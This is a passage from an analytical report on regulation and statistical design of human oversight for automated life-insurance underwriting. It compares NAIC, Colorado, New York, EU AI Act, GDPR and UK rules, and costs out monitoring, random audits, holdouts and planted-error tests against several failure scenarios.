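| Colorado's insurance regulation | Binding | No | No, insurers also need continuing monitoring |
| New York's circular letter | Guidance on existing state law | No | No, insurers also need discrimination tests |
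| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | No | Probably not, because overseers must be able to intervene |
| EIOPA Opinion | Guidance for supervisors | No | Depends on the risk |
| EU data protection regulation | Binding | No, but applicants can often demand a review | No |
| UK data protection law | Binding | No, but applicants can often demand a review | No |

### The American model bulletin

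Each US state regulates insurance separately, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts model texts that states can adopt. Its 2023 Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers has taken effect in roughly half the states, according to Mondaq.

The bulletin directs insurers to write down how they govern, test and monitor AI, with stronger controls where consumers could be harmed more. Insurers should consider what the system decides, how badly a mistake could hurt someone, how well they can explain the result and how much they rely on outside suppliers. They should also consider how much people take part in the final decision.

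The bulletin treats human involvement as one factor in judging a system's risk, but doesn't make it compulsory. The example insurer's engine accepts 24,000 people a year without an underwriter, so the company would need stronger testing than if the same software only summarised medical records. The bulletin calls for insurers to validate and retest their systems and look for drift, but doesn't prescribe a method. Random audits and continuous monitoring could both form part of that testing.

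The bulletin also doesn't replace the laws against unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices. The NAIC holds that existing state insurance laws apply whether people, algorithms or outside suppliers make the decisions (quoted in Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*). An insurer probably couldn't defend an unlawful decision by showing that its last audit found no problems.

Health claims are an exception to the general American approach. Since 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny treatment as medically unnecessary. The law covers requests for treatment rather than applications for life insurance, but it shows that legislators can require a person to make each adverse decision.

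### What American examiners may ask

The NAIC has also drafted an AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of optional questionnaires for state examiners. The first covers how many AI systems a company uses and what they do. The others cover its governance, its high-risk models and the data they use. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, the Supplement isn't a certification, a rating system or a new insurance law.

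Twelve states began testing the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some included it in examinations they had already planned, while others sent it as a separate questionnaire, according to NAIC meeting papers (2026). In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), the NAIC told states to spend more time on systems that could seriously harm consumers or an insurer's finances, and less on low-risk office software.

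Version 5.0, a draft published in August 2026, included a basic question about human oversight. Insurers had to discuss whether a "human in the loop" took part in decisions that directly affected consumers. They also had to cover high transaction volumes, how they found and resolved errors, and whether they had cut staff when they introduced the system. The draft said that its questions about an insurer's AI programme created no new requirements.

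An insurer can easily say it has a human in the loop without showing that the person does anything useful. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers, told the regulators in August that having a human in the loop was the most consistent answer companies gave him about AI governance. He mostly heard it in conversation and had seen little documentation.

Imsirovic suggested that an insurer should be able to give an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. That person also needs enough information, time and authority to question the software. He likewise considered a monitoring dashboard that never leads to change weak evidence of control. An insurer could instead show that, after a model drifted, it changed a threshold, restricted the model or added human review. His presentation didn't change AM Best's rating criteria.

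Version 7.0 of the Supplement is more demanding on this point. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes three things that regulators should consider about human review:

- whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether documented overrides actually occur;
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how well the AI tool performs;
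- whether the process supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can demonstrate this with measures such as override and escalation rates.

The first test could expose a common weakness, since most of the underwriters who used models in Larzelere's small survey could override them only sometimes. An examiner could look for cases where an underwriter wanted to change the result but a manager or a guideline prevented it.

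The second test covers a skill that many good underwriters may lack. An underwriter can understand heart disease without being able to tell whether a model's errors have increased. An insurer may therefore need underwriters to judge individual files, statisticians to judge the model, and a way for each group to raise problems with the other.

For the third test, an insurer should report its override rate and also check whether the overrides were right, because the rate counts both good and bad corrections. Results from planted errors would be more informative. An escalation rate has a similar limitation, since underwriters can escalate many harmless cases and still miss the dangerous ones.

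Examiners can also request documents instead of accepting a manager's description of the controls. Several commenters wanted the NAIC to adopt a formal framework for judging this evidence, but it declined. Version 7.0 refers examiners to the existing NAIC handbooks to decide when an interview needs corroboration.

The NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the national meeting of 14–17 November 2026, and the NAIC's *2026 Charges* lists the group's session for 16 November. Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still describes the vote as upcoming. Adoption is unconfirmed, so insurers should treat version 7.0 as a draft until the NAIC publishes the result.

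### What insurers objected to

Trade groups heavily criticised the pilot before it began, Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. In the dispute most relevant to human oversight, the American Council of Life Insurers wanted to exclude algorithms that don't decide autonomously. Regulators refused because such systems still influence people's decisions, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026).

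The refusal to exclude software from the Supplement when a person signs off on its output matters for accelerated underwriting, where an underwriter often approves offers that software has recommended. With that exclusion, examiners would have had less chance to discover that an underwriter approved every recommendation. Version 5.0 distinguishes automation, in which no person intervenes, from augmentation, in which the software suggests an answer to a person. It treats both as having a direct effect on consumers when they can determine who gets insurance or at what price.

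The regulators accepted other requests. In response to comments and discussion in December 2025, they limited several questions to material AI systems and deleted a reference to indirect effects, though the working group still had to confirm some of these edits. Version 6.0 then received more than 20 comment letters, and version 7.0 narrowed the questionnaires further.

The largest change in version 7.0 is that regulators can now leave out simpler models. These include generalised linear models, which combine the effects of factors such as age and driving record in a fixed formula, as well as rule-based systems and other fixed calculations. The justification is that insurers already submit such models to regulators when they file their rates.

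That reasoning is stronger for home and motor insurance than for life insurance, because states mostly don't approve life insurers' premium rates. Losing a simple rule in a software update can also do a lot of damage. But an examiner can still investigate a life insurer's rules engine, because the exclusion is discretionary, not automatic as the industry wanted.

Version 7.0 also dropped a question about testing for proxies, inputs that partly stand in for membership of a protected group. Discrimination laws still apply, but examiners lose a direct prompt to ask about one common cause of discrimination. The NAIC also removed a question about AI agents and limited the data questionnaire to high-risk models.

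Examiners may ask some new questions that favour stronger oversight, such as whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who developed it. They may also ask which changes require the insurer to approve the model again, revalidate it or monitor it more closely. An insurer that buys its model may have to explain how it learns about the supplier's changes.

One disagreement remains over what counts as harm. Version 5.0 defined an adverse consumer outcome as one that breaks insurance standards. Version 7.0 drops that condition, despite objections that the definition could then cover lawful price increases and refusals to renew. The broader definition is better for oversight because reviewers cannot know whether an adverse decision was lawful until they have examined it.

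The NAIC is developing separate rules for companies that sell data and models to insurers. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* (2026) reports that the first phase covers only home, motor and similar insurance, and includes a shared register of suppliers and annual declarations. Life insurers remain responsible for checking the models they buy.

### Colorado and New York

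Colorado has gone further than the NAIC by passing a law on insurers' use of outside consumer data, algorithms and predictive models. Its Regulation 10-1-1 has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the state extended it to private motor and health insurance in 2025.

The regulation requires a documented governance system overseen by the board, an inventory of models, a way to rank their risks and a process for handling complaints. Insurers must test their models for unfair discrimination, keep monitoring them for drift and report to the state on their compliance. An insurer therefore can't comply just by auditing a sample of files, but it doesn't need an underwriter to read every application.

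New York's financial regulator issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 in July 2024. The letter interprets existing law for insurers that use AI or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing. It sets out a three-step assessment:

1. The insurer checks whether its decisions have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group.
2. If they do, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation.
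3. If it finds one, it searches for a less discriminatory method that would meet the same business need.

For the first step, the letter lists several statistical measures that insurers could use but doesn't require a particular one.

New York also expects insurers to tell applicants the specific reasons for a refusal or a higher price, and the source of the information behind the decision. An applicant who knows the reasons can correct an error that a random audit would probably miss, since her file may not be in the sample.

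### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is intended to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life or health insurance. It doesn't put motor or home insurance in this category. Software that only performs a narrow preparatory task may also be exempt, but not if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as health or finances.

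The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a plain if-then rules engine may fall outside the Act. The definition does cover a model trained on data to predict whether an applicant smokes. Many underwriting engines combine rules with such models, and an insurer would have to examine how the two work together before treating the rules as outside the Act.

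Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems. The company that provides the system must enable people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

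Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't require a person to approve each insurance decision. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Because Article 14 has no similar rule for insurance, it is hard to read one into the general wording.

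A yearly audit of 1,200 files probably wouldn't satisfy Article 14 by itself. Auditors might discover that an engine had mispriced customers only months later, when overseers could no longer stop it. Continuous monitoring fits the requirement better if somebody has the authority to suspend the engine. But aggregate monitoring figures wouldn't help that person interpret an individual applicant's score, so the insurer needs both audits and monitoring.

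Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an insurer that uses a high-risk underwriting system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The insurer must also monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. An insurer that builds its own underwriting engine has the duties of both provider and user.

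The EU has postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, life insurers can operate high-risk engines without meeting Articles 14 and 26, although other laws already apply. Engines already in use by the new date will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. This exemption may not last long, since most insurers in Gen Re's mainly American survey had materially changed their underwriting programmes within a year.

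### EIOPA's Opinion

EIOPA's August 2025 Opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classifies as high-risk. It applies, for instance, to software that prices motor or home insurance, but not to life insurance pricing systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. In it, EIOPA explains existing insurance law to national supervisors.

Under the Opinion, insurers should maintain human oversight of an AI system from design to everyday use. The board remains responsible for the insurer's use of AI, and the insurer should document who does what. Compliance and audit staff have their own roles, and employees need training that suits their work. Appointing an AI officer or committee is optional.

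EIOPA wants the controls to be proportionate to the risk. A tool that sorts incoming emails needs less supervision than one that sets motor premiums for a million customers. If an insurer can't fully explain a complex model, it can compensate to some extent with other safeguards, such as closer human oversight. But the insurer has to decide whether closer oversight means reading more individual files, testing the model more often or restricting what the model can do.

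In an April 2026 letter, EIOPA warned that the AI Act could conflict with existing insurance and digital-security rules, according to Dillon Eustace's *Insurance Quarterly Legal and Regulatory Update* (2026). EIOPA also warned that supervision could be inconsistent if countries put authorities other than their existing insurance supervisors in charge of the AI Act. An insurer could then answer to two authorities that disagree on what counts as adequate human review.

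### The right to a human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individual applicants more directly, by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The restriction doesn't depend on the kind of software, so it covers rules engines as well as learned models.

An automatic refusal of life cover would probably qualify, since the regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An acceptance at the standard price is less likely to count, because the applicant gets what she asked for. A much higher price falls between these cases, and its effect depends partly on whether she can find affordable cover elsewhere.

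A company can make automated decisions about a person if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, explain her view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

The rules are stricter for health data, which an insurer can use in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A life insurer therefore can't justify solely automated underwriting of medical histories just by arguing that it is necessary for a contract.

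A random audit doesn't satisfy these rights. Suppose an engine automatically declines 2,000 people a year and 200 of them ask for a human review. A random 5% audit of the declines would cover 100 files, but only about 10 would belong to people who had asked. The insurer would still have to review the other 190. At 45 minutes each, reviewing all 200 requests would take 150 hours a year, compared with 1,500 hours for reviewing every decline.

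Reviews on request can miss errors because an applicant may not realise that the engine made a mistake. A healthy person whose record the engine has confused with someone else's might assume that the insurer has a good reason to decline her. The cost argument for reviewing every decline therefore still applies when people have a legal right to complain.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Companies can't necessarily avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person sign the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans.

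A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose how it had reached the score and to delete data she considered wrong. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the lending decisions and that it only supplied information.

The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to make or continue a contract. The German court had reported that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, applicants would lose protection even though the software had effectively decided the outcome. The bank also couldn't explain a calculation that only the agency understood.

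A similar situation could arise in life insurance if a supplier calculated a mortality score from credit data and the insurer's underwriter declined almost every applicant below a cutoff. The score might count as an automated decision by the supplier, even though an underwriter signed each refusal. The argument for this would be weaker if a low score only led the underwriter to order medical records, and those records then determined the outcome.

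The Court didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow a score for a company to be relying "strongly" on it. An insurer whose underwriters reject 90% of low-scoring applicants can't assume that accepting the other 10% keeps it outside Article 22. It would need to show that underwriters considered other evidence and could decide against the score, particularly when the score was poor.

### The present law in the United Kingdom

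The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025's provisions on automated decisions took effect. Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. In judging this, a company must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

The new law makes it easier to automate significant decisions that don't use sensitive data. Companies can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided that they supply safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

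Life insurers gain less from this change because they use health data. They still need explicit consent, unless the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or covered by law. British law recognises certain insurance purposes under this exception, so insurers don't always need consent. The safeguards apply in either case.

*Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published before the 2025 Act, explains what makes human involvement meaningful. Reviewers must take an active part in the decision and have the authority and competence to disagree with the software. They should consider its recommendation, all the available data and other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the software and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as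 solely automated.

Underwriters also routinely agree with an engine when it is accurate, so an insurer should keep evidence of genuine review, such as underwriters' notes and any decisions they recorded before seeing the engine's output.

If the example insurer issues a policy automatically and an auditor reads the file six months later, the original decision was still made without human involvement. The audit may help the insurer improve the engine and demonstrate good governance, but if an applicant contests a refusal, a person has to reconsider that case.

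### Percentages and numerical thresholds

None of these rules sets a minimum percentage of underwriting decisions for people to audit, comparable to Fannie Mae's 10% sample for mortgage lenders. They also don't set a probability of error above which an application must go to an underwriter.

The numbers that do appear serve other purposes. Version 5.0 of the NAIC Supplement used a materiality threshold, a dollar amount that determined which systems an insurer had to report. The regulator could set the amount or accept the insurer's own figure. Version 7.0 removes the threshold from the first questionnaire and leaves materiality to general guidance.

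In a 2023 draft, Colorado's insurance division proposed a threshold for discrimination tests. A life insurer would have had to investigate its model further if approval rates for two racial or ethnic groups differed by at least five percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The threshold wouldn't have determined which applications a person had to read.

American examiners also use error tolerances when they sample an insurer's files. The NAIC's Market Regulation Handbook traditionally sets them at 7% for claims and 10% for other practices, including underwriting. An error here means a breach of insurance rules, such as a missing notice to an applicant. A life insurer shouldn't treat 10% as an acceptable rate of severe underwriting errors, because these could be financially disastrous without breaking any rule the examiner checks.

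Because there is no official audit percentage, an insurer has to justify its own. The example insurer could explain to an examiner that 1,200 random audits give it a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points around a 2% error rate, and that it audits older applicants more heavily because their errors cost more. It could also show the cases where audit results led it to change a rule. This would be better evidence of oversight than a 5% audit rate alone.

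## Which failures does each design find first?

Continuous monitoring quickly finds sudden changes in the engine's decisions. Random audits can find changes in the honesty or health of the people it accepts, but they take months. The table shows how long each design would take to find each of four failures at the example insurer. The monitoring uses a weekly control chart of the acceptance rate. The audit checks 100 random accepted cases a month and raises an alarm if it finds six or more severe errors.

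| Failure | Weekly chart | Monthly audit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software fault raises acceptance from 60% to 66% | About 1.5 weeks | About 35 months from severe errors alone | 70 wrong acceptances before the chart's alarm |
| False applications double severe errors from 2% to 4% | Never | About 4.7 months | 186 extra severe errors before the audit's alarm |
| The engine has wrongly refused people since launch | Never | Never | 200 wrong refusals a year |
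| Underwriters approve every referred case | Never | Never | 480 extra severe errors a year |

The audit times assume that the number of severe errors follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. They also assume that auditors recognise every severe error and get their evidence immediately, which makes the audit look better than it would be in practice.

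The costs differ too. At $250 each for full underwriting, 1,200 audits cost $300,000 a year. Suppose monitoring costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure) for software and part of an analyst's time. That cost should rise little with the number of applications.

### A software fault

Suppose an update drops several referral rules and acceptance jumps from 60% to 66%. In a week with 800 applications, chance typically moves the acceptance rate by about 1.7 points. The chart's upper limit is set three times that distance above 60%, at 65.2%. With a true rate of 66%, about 68% of weekly figures exceed the limit, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.5 weeks. By then the engine has accepted about 70 people it should have referred.

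False alarms are rare with limits this wide. Maghsoodloo, in notes on industrial quality control, gives a rate of 27 in 10,000 samples, or about one every 370 weeks.

The audit is much slower if auditors count only severe errors. Suppose 5% of the extra acceptances are severe errors. The overall rate of severe errors then rises only from 2% to about 2.3%, and auditors wait about 35 months on average for a month with six of them. By then, the engine has wrongly accepted about 7,000 people.

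Auditors who also check whether the engine followed its own rules would do far better. About nine of the 100 files they read each month would belong to people the engine should have referred, so they would probably notice the fault in the first month. The insurer should have them record broken rules even when the applicant turns out to be healthy.

### False applications

Suppose more applicants learn that the insurer rarely tests anyone, and severe errors double from 2% to 4%. The false applications look like honest ones, so the acceptance rate stays at 60% and the chart doesn't show the increase in errors.

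The audit finds an average of four severe errors a month instead of two. The chance of finding six or more, which triggers the alarm, rises from 1.7% to 21.5%, so the alarm takes about 4.7 months on average. If nothing has changed, the audit gives a false alarm about once every 60 months. The engine accepts 40 extra severe errors a month, or about 186 before the alarm. At the earlier figure of $8,000 each, those 186 errors cost nearly $1.5 million.

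The insurer could do slightly better without auditing more files by using a cumulative-sum chart. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* describes how this method also works for counts of rare events. If the chart adds up each month's severe errors in excess of three and raises an alarm when the total reaches four, the average wait falls to about 4.2 months, with a false alarm about once every 85 months.

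Waiting for medical records delays audits of policies the insurer has already issued. Swinton and Myslinski of Munich Re report in *EHR Retro Study: Traditional APS replacement* that a doctor's report costs $80 on average and can often take weeks. If it takes six weeks, the engine accepts another 60 extra severe errors during that time. Electronic records are faster. Munich Re reports that 74% of the records delivered by MIB arrive in less than a day, though nearly half of requests still produce no records.

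Missing records can do more damage than late ones. If only 55 of the 100 reports arrive, then after severe errors double, the auditors will find about 2.2 of them a month, and an alarm limit of six would take about 40 months to trigger. Lowering the limit to four would cut the wait to about 5.5 months, with a false alarm every 39 months. An insurer should therefore base its alarm limit on the number of audits it completes.

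Holdouts avoid the wait for records, but applicants can withdraw. Swiss Re has seen withdrawal rates from 10% to well over 30%. If half of the new false applicants withdraw when the insurer asks for a blood test, auditors will find three severe errors a month instead of four. The average wait then grows to about 12 months, and the engine accepts nearly 480 extra severe errors. If all of them withdraw, auditors will never detect the change from the holdouts.

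### Wrongly refused applicants

At the example insurer, underwriters decide every application the engine doesn't accept. Suppose the insurer now lets the engine decline 2,000 of these applicants a year outright, and a badly written asthma rule causes it to decline 200 of them wrongly. The insurer could audit all 24,000 accepted cases without finding any of those 200 applicants.

Monitoring also fails, because the refusal rate never changes if the rule has been wrong since launch. Even if a later update introduced the mistake, the 200 extra refusals would amount to only four a week, and a weekly chart would take more than a year on average to raise an alarm.

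The insurer can find the problem by fully underwriting a random sample of refusals. If it checked 200 a year, it would find about 20 that were wrong, giving a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15% for the rate of wrong refusals. It would have an 83% chance of finding at least one in the first month. The checks would cost $50,000 a year, and the insurer could offer cover to the people it had wrongly refused.

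Overcharged applicants are easier to find in holdouts than in post-issue audits, because Swiss Re assumes that most of them walk away before buying.

### Reviewers who approve everything

In the earlier staffing example, underwriters found 60% of the 800 severe errors among the 16,000 referred applications. If they start approving every referral, the insurer will issue another 480 bad policies a year, the same number its engine accepts without referral.

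The dashboard might look better because underwriters complete every review, the backlog disappears and applicants get faster answers. The acceptance chart doesn't change because it measures the engine's decisions. The override rate would fall, but a manager could take this as a sign the engine had improved. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a similar risk, in which the dashboard stays green although nobody can explain who really owned a decision.

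The random audit misses the problem too, because it covers only cases that the engine accepted. The insurer could instead plant five known errors a month in the underwriters' queue. If underwriters still find 60% of errors, they have only a 1% chance of missing all five, so a month in which they find none would be strong evidence that they have stopped checking.

### Should insurers check every file?

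FurtherAI (2026), a company that sells audit software, argues that insurers should have software check every file, because violations cluster in particular agencies or types of business and a random sample can miss them. One reinsurer sampled 20 customers from each managing general agent, a firm that underwrites policies on an insurer's behalf. If 5% of an agent's policies broke the guidelines, a sample of 20 would have a 36% chance of missing them all.

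Checking every file against a correct copy of the rules could expose the software fault on the first day by flagging the wrong acceptances. It could also flag cases in which underwriters approved something the guidelines prohibit. However, a checker that received the same faulty update would repeat the software's mistake.

A full review can miss more than FurtherAI claims, because an application that hides an illness can still comply with every guideline. The checks FurtherAI describes also cover only issued policies, so they leave out refused applicants. In FurtherAI's main figures, automated data gathering cut a reinsurer's audits from about 200 hours to 110, but FurtherAI doesn't report whether those audits found more violations.

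UnderwriteMe sells software that compares applications with medical records obtained after the sale, which could reveal false applications. The company claims a 98% detection rate in tests with four British life insurers (UnderwriteMe, 2026). The footnote to that figure describes underwriters' time savings and doesn't explain how the company measured detection. UnderwriteMe doesn't report how often the software's findings are false.

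Even if the 98% figure is right, the software can only read records that arrive. If it received records for 55% of customers, it would detect about 54% of the misrepresentations in a sample.

The time savings are more useful. UnderwriteMe reports that review time fell by 75% for clean files and by more than half for flagged ones. If the example insurer spends half an hour on each of 1,200 post-issue audits and 20% have adverse findings (the rate Pacific Life Re reports), the same savings would cut the work from 600 hours to about 180. With the software, underwriters could read about 4,000 files in the original 600 hours, but the reports would cost $320,000 at $80 each.

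UnderwriteMe's owner, Pacific Life Re, is a reinsurer, so it also benefits from more auditing. It acknowledges that reinsurers carry long-term mortality risk and rely on audits to check their prices. The insurer bears most of the inconvenience of audits, while its reinsurer gets better information about the risks they share.

Munich Re defends random holdouts as an unbiased way to measure an underwriting programme. A Munich Re director called them the "gold standard" in an InsuranceNewsNet report, though she recommended combining them with post-issue audits. Munich Re says holdouts exist to measure risk and that insurers shouldn't use them mainly to catch bad applicants.

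The example insurer's 1,200 holdouts would prevent about 24 severe errors a year, saving $192,000, but they cost $300,000. If it instead chose 1,200 suspicious applicants with a 10% error rate, it would prevent 120 errors and save $960,000. Random holdouts are therefore a poor way to catch errors, but only a random sample can show whether errors have doubled across the whole business.

The claim that holdouts are unbiased is weaker, because applicants who lie can withdraw. Munich Re also wants to replace some blood tests and exams with digital medical records, which would reduce delays and probably withdrawals. But an insurer that replaced all its tests and exams would lose its best evidence of undisclosed smoking.

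Matthew Arthurs makes a third argument in his Insurance Thought Leadership article, which also promotes his books and governance method. He describes an insurer whose AI goes from making 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000, while the share that people review falls from 10% to 5%. NIST also lists the difficulty of expanding human monitoring during rapid rollouts as a barrier to effective oversight.

In Arthurs's example, the number of reviews rises from 100 a week to 250, so the error rate becomes easier to measure. But the harm can still grow. If the example insurer accepted five times as many people and kept auditing 100 a month, it would detect a doubling in about 4.7 months, as before. By then, it would have accepted about 930 extra severe errors instead of 186. An insurer that grows should increase its audits to limit the losses before an alarm, even if its estimates are already precise.

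### A combined design

The example insurer needs a combination of methods to cover all four failures. The table shows the cost of one combination, using the earlier figures, including $155 for an audit based on a doctor's report.

| Part | Cases a year | Yearly cost | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 40,000 | $100,000 | Find software faults, failed data feeds and unusual agencies |
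| Random holdouts | 900 | $225,000 | Measure severe errors and find hidden smokers |
| Random post-issue audits | 300 | $46,500 | Find hidden illness, including in people who would have withdrawn from a holdout |
| Targeted audits | 300 | $46,500 | Investigate suspicious agencies and large policies |
| Sampled refusals | 200 | $50,000 | Find people the engine wrongly refuses |
| Planted errors | 60 | $4,500 | Test underwriters |

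The total is $472,500, or about $12 per application. This excludes customers who leave because of a holdout. For comparison, the engine's 480 severe errors cost $3.84 million a year.

The insurer still completes 100 random audits a month, 75 before issue and 25 after. It has to request about 45 doctors' reports a month to get 25 back. The two kinds of audit find different errors, so the insurer should keep the mix constant and report the results separately as well as together.

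It should also exclude the results of targeted audits from the error rate for random audits, as Swiss Re recommends. Large policies are an obvious target. In the Society of Actuaries survey by Klein and Li, one company aimed to audit every straight-through policy above $1 million and 25% of the rest.

Monitoring should continue after the sale. Risk & Regulatory Consulting, in slides published by the NAIC, lists early claims and early lapses among its performance measures. Swiss Re warns that the customers an insurer has misjudged are the most likely to keep their policies. If honest customers cancel more often, the share of severe errors among the remaining policies will rise even though the engine hasn't changed.

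### When to widen or narrow the review

Arthurs suggests increasing review after a material change to a model or its data, a spike in overrides or complaints, unexpected differences between customer groups, or a new product launch. For the example insurer, six severe errors in a month should also trigger more audits.

The insurer could then double its random audits to 200 a month for two months and treat the increase as real if it finds 12 or more severe errors. It has an 87% chance of finding that many if the true rate is 4%, and an 11% chance if the rate is still 2%. But if the increase is real, waiting for confirmation would let through another 80 severe errors beyond those expected at a 2% rate, so the insurer should send its largest policies to underwriters in the meantime.

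Narrowing the review saves money but lengthens the time to an alarm. The table prices every audit at the $250 cost of a holdout.

| Audits a month | Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a doubling | Extra severe errors accepted | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 53 months | 7.0 months | 280 | $150,000 |
| 100 | 6 | 60 months | 4.7 months | 186 | $300,000 |
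| 200 | 9 | 47 months | 2.5 months | 98 | $600,000 |

Halving the audit from 100 cases to 50 saves $150,000 a year, but the holdouts then prevent about 12 fewer severe errors, worth $96,000, so the net saving is $54,000. With the smaller audit, a doubling in severe errors would cost about $750,000 more before the insurer detected it. Halving the audit therefore saves money only if such a doubling happens less than about once in 14 years.

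An insurer can still reduce its audits, but Arthurs argues that it should be able to show the evidence that justified the reduction. The example insurer might require a year with no confirmed alarms or major software changes, and then cut its audits gradually.

The insurer should never switch the random audit off. If severe errors doubled at the start of a six-month pause in the audit, the insurer would take almost 11 months on average to detect the change and would accept about 430 extra severe errors in that time.

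### What a small insurer would drop first

A small insurer should drop the weekly charts first. If it accepts 2,000 customers a year, it receives about 67 applications a week. The limits on its acceptance chart would be 18 percentage points either side of 60%, so a jump to 66% would rarely trigger an alarm. The $100,000 monitoring cost would also be $50 per accepted customer, compared with about $4 at the example insurer.

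The small insurer could combine its figures by quarter, but it would then wait longer for each result. In an example from SAS, a statistical software company, combining needle-stick injuries, which are rare, into four-week periods prevents excessive alarms, but data become available only every four weeks. With about 800 applications a quarter, the small insurer would detect the software fault after about 1.5 quarters, or more than four months. It would do better to submit test applications after each software update and check every day that its data feeds work.

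It could also do without software that re-reads every file, which even FurtherAI says may not be worth setting up for small, stable programmes. Sampling refusals is unnecessary if the engine declines only about 170 people a year, because one underwriter could review them all in about 125 hours.

A small insurer that has to reduce oversight should cut the random audit last. With 300 audits a year and an alarm limit of four severe errors a quarter, it would detect a doubling in severe errors after about eight and a half months, with a false alarm about once in four years. This is slower than at the example insurer, but only about 28 extra severe errors would occur before the alarm.
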